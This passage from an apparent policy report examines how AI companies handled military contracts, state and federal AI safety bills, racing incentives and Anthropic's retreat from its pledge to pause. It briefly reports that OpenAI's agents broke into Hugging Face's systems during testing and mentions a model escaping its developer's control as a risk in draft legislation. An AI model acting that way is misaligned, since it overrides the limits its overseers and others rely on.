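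In February 2025 Google removed those exclusions. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking it to refuse.

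According to press reports, the contract stated that Google's models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no power to veto a lawful military decision, so the company might have no way to enforce that intention.

### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the contract

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the contract and published an account of his efforts to prevent it. He began outside the company, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where he lobbied the organisers to support Anthropic publicly. The audience backed a statement almost unanimously in a show of hands, but the promised vote of members never took place.

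Inside Google, Turner organised a petition to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, which more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. Dean agreed to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also proposed a body to review military uses of Google's AI, with Dean in charge, but Dean did not champion the idea. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal if he had used all his influence.

Turner then wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to send his proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed. He reminded both men that in 2018 they had promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind had signed the same pledge.

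Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google said publicly that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That position is compatible with the contract's statement of intent but hard to reconcile with Google's 2018 principles, which excluded weapons outright until Google deleted that section.

Turner's account comes from one side, and he may not know what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai in private. Hassabis may also have lacked the power to refuse, because Google owns DeepMind. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, argued that Hassabis had relied on building trust with Google after the ethics board promised in 2014 came to nothing, and that the Pentagon contract was the test of that approach. Turner's resignation became public around the time Hassabis published a July 2026 essay calling for a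 body to set standards for frontier AI.

### Why did protest work in 2018 and fail in 2026?

The most important change was probably how much Google stood to lose by refusing. In 2018 its managers told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, although they hoped it would lead to larger contracts, and the Pentagon did not threaten to punish the company for leaving. By April 2026 Google had seen what happened to Anthropic. Lin had blocked the broadest sanctions a month before Google signed, but an appeals court could have restored them. Google also had more government business to lose, including a share of a military cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

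The Pentagon also had more alternatives. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted its demand, so a refusal by Google would not have denied the military an advanced model. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the companies could have "closed ranks" behind Anthropic but let the administration play them off against each other. Employees at OpenAI and Google had called for this solidarity in their joint letter. The two companies' leaders voiced some support for Anthropic but signed separate contracts.

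Employees had less bargaining power too. About 3,000 people signed the first Maven letter, when Google's workforce was less than half its 2026 size, and about a dozen resigned. In 2026 far fewer signed, and when Turner published his account, he was the only employee known to have resigned over the contract. Google had also become harsher towards protesters. In 2024 it had dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, which may have discouraged others from risking their jobs.

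Belfield also attributes the earlier success to timing. Experts are most persuasive before a company has settled its position, and in 2018 Google had no published rules on military AI. By 2026 its leaders had written such rules, defended them for years and then removed the main restriction, so the employees were asking managers to reverse a recent decision. It isn't possible to tell how much each of these differences mattered, because they all weakened protest at the same time.

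### Should the companies have given way?

OpenAI and Google responded to an outsider when they accepted the Pentagon's terms, but that doesn't make their decisions good, and Anthropic's refusal wasn't necessarily good either. Some people see the refusal as a company overruling an elected government. Altman said he was frightened by the prospect of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, argues that the military faces uncertainty if a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Soldiers may depend on a system in an emergency, when there is no time to negotiate over an ambiguous restriction.

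This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weaker one for trying to stop Anthropic from doing business with any military contractor, even on work unrelated to defence. The appeal to elected government also depends on the law already reflecting what voters want. Amodei objected that AI had made new kinds of surveillance possible before lawmakers had considered them, so a use could be lawful only because nobody had thought to prohibit it.

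### What refusing cost Anthropic

Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported that February. The label could cost much more, because it could drive away defence contractors and other customers who wanted to avoid trouble with the government. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. It had reason to emphasise its losses in court, but even the judges who refused to suspend the label accepted that the company would probably suffer harm.

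Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Its app attracted new users, and people chalked praise outside its offices and criticism outside OpenAI's. A reputation for keeping its word may have helped it recruit and retain researchers who cared about safety. Giving in could have driven some of them away, so Amodei had both moral and commercial reasons to refuse.

However, he could not have counted on those gains when he made the decision. Hegseth told him about the penalty three days before the deadline, and the rush of new users came only after he refused. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, so popularity with consumers was unlikely to make up for losing corporate customers. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that an AI leader will sometimes accept a serious penalty for a stated principle.

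Anthropic's refusal is also evidence about the argument that a company achieves nothing by holding back if its rivals will carry on. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers were available, and OpenAI proved him right within hours of the deadline, but Anthropic still refused. Refusing did not require Anthropic to stop training better models, though. In the same year, the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Such a pause could have left it behind its rivals.

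## Have the companies backed the regulation their leaders called for?

A law that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of holding back alone. AI leaders have said since 2023 that they want such rules, but their companies have lobbied against several bills that would have imposed them.

Altman made the best-known request when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to audit the models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

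Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although some uses of it might be. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. That month the European Parliament adopted a version of the law that did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the change. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within two days.

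This was less of a contradiction than it seemed, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified, and he had asked for licences only for very capable models, which GPT-3 was not. His later statements are harder to reconcile with the testimony. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 he wrote that President Trump's new executive order, which ruled out licensing, "gets the balance right", according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

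### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have had to protect it from theft, set up a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

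The bill contained the audits and safety standards that Altman had requested, though it did not create licences. OpenAI opposed it in a letter of 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the law would apply to any company doing business in California, even if it moved out of the state. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

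OpenAI endorsed three federal bills that summer. One would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but the institute's standards would have been voluntary. None of the three would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model.

Anthropic wrote on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It mainly objected that the state could punish a developer for poor precautions before any harm had occurred, even though nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It preferred to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a bad plan led to a catastrophe. It also wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

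Legislators accepted much of this in mid-August. They removed the agency and limited the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company from breaking the law. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, although Wiener had changed it to meet the company's concerns.

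Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI developers. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The companies' lobbying may have influenced him, but so may opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

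### What the companies said about the next three laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or prohibit unsafe releases. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

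The table gives each company's position at the time.

| Company | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it five days before the final vote | Criticised it before the legislature's vote; welcomed the amended law | No clear position before it became law |
| OpenAI | Asked for an exemption for companies that met federal or EU standards; welcomed the law after Newsom signed it | No endorsement before the vote; welcomed the amended law | No clear position before it became law |
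| Google | No endorsement; its trade groups opposed the bill | No clear position | No clear position |
| Meta | No endorsement; called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it | Belonged to an industry alliance that called the bill unworkable | No clear position |
| xAI | No clear position | No clear position | No clear position |

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the only endorsement in the table that came early enough to help a bill pass. Even Anthropic disliked the first version of the RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that key definitions were too broad or unclear, that a company might not get a chance to correct a mistake, and that the fines could hurt smaller firms. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, replied that it did not apply to small companies.

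In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But in August 2025 he had asked Newsom in a letter to have California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, so the exemption could have spared it most of the new state duties.

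OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited its liability. The bill would have protected a developer from lawsuits over a catastrophe it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI told Munis (2026) that it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework".

### The attempt to block state laws

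In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House in March for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, and OpenAI had suggested that companies could cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return. Microsoft and Anthropic did not ask for preemption, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the Republican proposal.

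*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic irritated the White House by lobbying members of Congress to vote against the freeze. Amodei proposed a national transparency standard instead, in an essay that CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarises. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the budget bill.

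The freeze would have cancelled state rules without creating any national ones. A company that objected to SB 1047 only because it wanted Congress to act first had little reason to want this freeze. Anthropic's opposition to the freeze is therefore good evidence that it wanted some binding rules in 2025. OpenAI asked for preemption in exchange for voluntary cooperation, which suggests that it did not yet want binding rules.

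### Election spending and subpoenas

Some AI executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wanted a single national framework for AI. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's main sponsor, who was running for Congress.

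In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political committees, which concentrated on state elections. On those figures, Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times as much for the midterm elections as Anthropic had donated. But these were early commitments, not final spending, and Public First Action hoped to raise at least $50 million in total.

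*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) describes Brockman as the PAC's biggest donor and reports that Lehane is seen as a force behind it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Goldman that the PAC was attacking politicians for "pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to defeat a legislator whose law the company had welcomed. Lawmakers therefore had reason to wonder which position OpenAI would defend, though Brockman could reply that his donations are a personal matter.

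On 19 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted Encode's documents about the bill and Calvin's private messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees. At least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas that year.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Musk. After Calvin publicly described his experience in October, Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode because it had filed a brief supporting Musk. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on it. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

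Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money, but it doesn't fit the request for documents about SB 53, a state bill, very well. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the request doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to obstruct the bill. Still, a small charity may hesitate to criticise a company if that means paying lawyers to answer a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

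### OpenAI's change of position

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted the rules to apply to the handful of best-funded laboratories and to cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. He also wanted companies to be required to tell any other organisation whose systems a model broke into during testing, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's in July.

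Lehane also endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on approving independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make biological weapons harder to build

OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because its models had recently become much more capable. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could no longer affect a vote, but it could still encourage Newsom to sign them. None would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model.

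OpenAI did not credit its critics. Its explanation is plausible, given Astra's hacking abilities. But the break-in had also exposed the company to lawsuits and stricter legislation, so its leaders had a practical reason to help write the rules.

### What happened to the federal bills

By September Congress had two serious proposals. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July the two lawmakers introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish model cards and risk plans, accept independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan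 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also bar states from adding new duties in those areas.

OpenAI backed the bill's audit requirement on 15 September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). It had never before publicly supported a federal law that would force it to accept outside assessment, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026). The endorsement covered only the audit requirement. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) noted that no AI bill had reached a vote of the full House.

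In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a stricter bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block certain unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that developers were already giving Senate staff comments on the text. OpenAI was the most supportive of them, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

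The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary accord with Trump. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that, according to Cruz, the senators did not yet agree on the bill and a committee could not consider it before the November election. In October, unnamed sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that a deal had been close until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, the sources said Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks to the public and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models. Anthropic may have delayed the agreement, but the senators already disagreed among themselves in September.

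### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was also circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

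Safety campaigners reacted angrily. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because auditors could certify themselves and the government could never set standards for them. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm the developer and its users, but the draft did not mention the harm that leaving the model on sale might cause. Hashim did praise the sections on security and automated AI research.

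The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). Anthropic could argue that its draft met this condition. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

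Anthropic had a specific reason to want limits on the Commerce Department, which had forced it to withdraw its two best models in June. That makes the motive for the draft hard to judge. If Anthropic thought the department had treated it arbitrarily, it might sincerely want a judge to check such decisions, but the same clause would protect its revenue even if officials had good reason to stop a model.

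The campaigners won a concession, though it concerned the wording of a proposal and required no sacrifice from Anthropic. Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself, and that his staff had gone further than he intended.

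### Bad faith or bad bills?

Kokotajlo and Saunders believed that Altman wanted credit for supporting regulation without being regulated. OpenAI's record up to 2025 largely fits that view. The company asked for a licensing agency that Congress was unlikely to create, then opposed a state bill that had a real chance of passing. It endorsed federal bills that would not bind it, and welcomed SB 53 and the RAISE Act once it could no longer stop them.

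However, people with nothing to gain also support regulation in general while opposing particular bills. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. A company can also reasonably support regulation but oppose a particular bill, especially when a first attempt at regulating a new technology is vague or hard to comply with.

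Opposition to a bill is therefore weak evidence of bad faith on its own. Whether a company named the clauses it disliked and supported the bill once legislators had changed them would be more revealing. Anthropic named such clauses in SB 1047 and came close to supporting the amended bill. OpenAI did neither in its letter, since it objected to any state law on the subject.

The timing of a company's support and the new duties a bill would impose also help to separate the two explanations. A company that wants regulation should support a bill while the outcome is still in doubt, and accept duties that go beyond what it already does. SB 53 mostly turned existing promises into law, so even Anthropic's early endorsement committed it to little that was new. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's audits is stronger evidence that it wants regulation, because the bill had not passed and OpenAI could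 not have chosen to stop the audits later. Private documents would be better evidence still. If OpenAI's comments on the Senate draft showed that it had tried to weaken the clauses that Lehane praised in public, that would support the suspicion of bad faith, while an attempt to strengthen them would count against it.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would give the companies the national rules they have requested without freeing them from stricter state laws. If OpenAI and Anthropic campaign for the bill anyway, it will be much harder to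 argue that they wanted federal regulation mainly to escape state laws.

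## Why do leaders resist outside influence?

AI leaders usually blame the competition when they refuse an outsider's request, as Pichai did in 2023 and Amodei did at Davos in 2026. An example with two companies shows how this reasoning works and what would change it.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced. Each must decide whether to slow down for six months to work on safety or to race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. They share a market worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5 points, but if only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both companies, so each company that races subtracts 2 points from each company's total.

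A company that races alone ends up with 9 − 2 = 7 points, and its rival with 1 − 2 = −1. If both race, they split the market but each loses 4 points to the danger, so each ends up with 5 − 4 = 1.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, for 5 points each, than race together for 1. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B slows down, and 1 instead of −1 if B races. The same is true for B, so they both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless. By racing, A gains 4 points of the market and loses only 2 to danger, because B bears the rest of the danger that A creates. In reality, people who own no part of either company would bear most of the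 danger.

Changing the rules changes the best choice.

| Change to the example | A's best choice if B slows down | A's best choice if B races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Race (7 against 5) | Race (1 against −1) |
| A fine of 3 points for racing | Slow down (5 against 4) | Slow down (−1 against −2) |
| Monthly inspections | Slow down (5 against 2) | Race (1 against 0.7) |
| A large lead for A | Slow down (8 against 7) | Slow down (5 against 4) |

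A fine works if it is larger than 2 points, the net gain from racing. Neither company then has to trust the other.

Inspections let a company find out that its rival is cheating and start racing too, though they don't punish anyone. Suppose the points build up evenly over the six months. If A cheats and inspectors catch it after one month, it gets one month of racing alone and five months of racing against B, or (7 + 5) ÷ 6 = 2 points. In general, A gets 1 + *m* points if its cheating goes undetected for *m* months, so A gains by cheating only if detection takes more than four months. But if A expects B to race whatever happens, A should race from the start. Inspections can keep an agreement going, but each company still needs a reason to believe that the other will join.

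In the last row, A is so far ahead that it holds 8 points of the market when both go at the same speed. Racing alone for six months would shift only one point, which isn't worth 2 points of danger. B also has little to gain in six months, but a real rival might hope to catch up over several years, so A would want to slow down only while its lead lasted.

The result also depends on how dangerous A thinks racing is. If each racing company lowered both companies' scores by 5 points instead of 2, A would do better to slow down even if B did not. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. A leader who believes that needs another argument for racing. The usual one is that a careless rival would create most of the danger anyway, so one careful company could remove little of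 it by stopping.

### Why a conditional pledge costs so little

The hunger strikers of 2025 asked Hassabis for a conditional pledge. In the example, A could promise to slow down if B does. As long as B races, A also races and gets 1 point, just as it would have without the pledge. If B slowed down, A could break its promise and get 7 points, unless someone was checking. A leader who is confident the others will refuse can therefore make the pledge without giving anything up, and take credit for it.

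Conditional pledges still have some value. If A and B both make one and mean it, they can move from 1 point each to 5 points each, and neither has to risk going first. A leader who won't make even a conditional pledge also gives outsiders reason to suspect that competition isn't the real obstacle.

To make a pledge credible, a company would have to name the rivals that must agree, since "all the other major companies" lets a single holdout release everyone from the pledge. It would also have to define what it would stop, such as any training run above a certain amount of computation, and admit inspectors early enough for them to be ready when an agreement began. A contract or a law could then penalize cheating. A company can publish its terms and admit inspectors without waiting for anyone else, but Hassabis's answer at Davos included none of these measures.

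### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made the competitive argument in most detail when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it so that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

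Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it moved stricter future measures, such as security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models, to its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it would grade itself on but did not consider binding.

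An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has one, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
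- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises are close to the cases in the example where slowing down makes sense: when a company has a large lead, and when its rival is verifiably slowing down too. They don't cover the situation that worries outsiders most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. The standard of evidence is also high, and Anthropic decides whether it has enough.

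These promises may already matter, because on 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is also meant to define a "highly capable" model. The remaining questions are how close its rivals are and how good their safeguards are, and no outsider has the power to decide them.

### Kaplan's reasons and the company's

Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the policy to Time magazine. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

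Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation when it announced the change. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would alert other companies and governments, but its test results were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Washington had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, Anthropic thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

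In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In the two-company example, A's pause at least removes A's share of the danger, but if Anthropic is right, a lone pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

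### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". They were alluding to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy. Semafor reported that, after the change, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

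Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the promise. Many who feared a catastrophe had accepted Anthropic's work on powerful models as part of a compromise in which the company would stop if it couldn't meet its own conditions. He also points out that the old exception applied when a rival reached the dangerous level first and Anthropic would add little to the risk. The new policy allows Anthropic to reach that level first.

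Anthropic's defenders reply that it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep one it wouldn't honour. Sam Bowman, who works on safety at the company, admitted that "we misjudged what the environment would look like", but argued that the new transparency commitments still mattered to some degree. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The declaration of November 2026 fits this argument, since Anthropic announced that it had crossed an important threshold when crossing it no longer obliged the company to stop.

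The charge that Anthropic broke a promise still seems fair. The company did not violate the policy's text, because it had always reserved the right to revise it. But its employees had cited the commitment to pause when answering critics, and the company did little to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to change the policy. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should abandon it, but also that the company should answer for having made the promise.

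Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. On 2 April it added that it might pause in situations the appendix did not cover, a change it described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" such a pause. On 29 April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it narrowed the definition of one biological-weapons threshold.

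Under version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic must now disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but it no longer has to show the full version to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. None of the revisions restored the promise to pause. The frequent changes also make it harder for a rival to rely on Anthropic's conditional promises when deciding whether to slow down.

### How much money is at stake

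Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public show what its leaders think they could lose. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice and took a $2.0 billion charge for its donation-matching programme.

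Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over about two decades, but to make them Anthropic needs customers who will keep paying for its models. It would owe the money even if it stopped training new models, though during a pause it could still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research.

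Customers respond quickly to better products elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that summer is a slow season.

A six-month pause would not bankrupt Anthropic, though. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its leaders have more reason to fear losing the market to a rival during the pause. He also reads the filing as a bet on AI systems that improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build them. An outsider who asks the company to slow down automated AI research is therefore asking it to delay the central part of its business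 plan.

### Investors and staff

A company competing for investors as it prepares to go public has little wish to announce a delay to its next model. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares, and it published its prospectus on 26 October. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that it could be one of three American companies to list that year at more than $1 trillion, while Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI listings at once, which would favour whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI went first.

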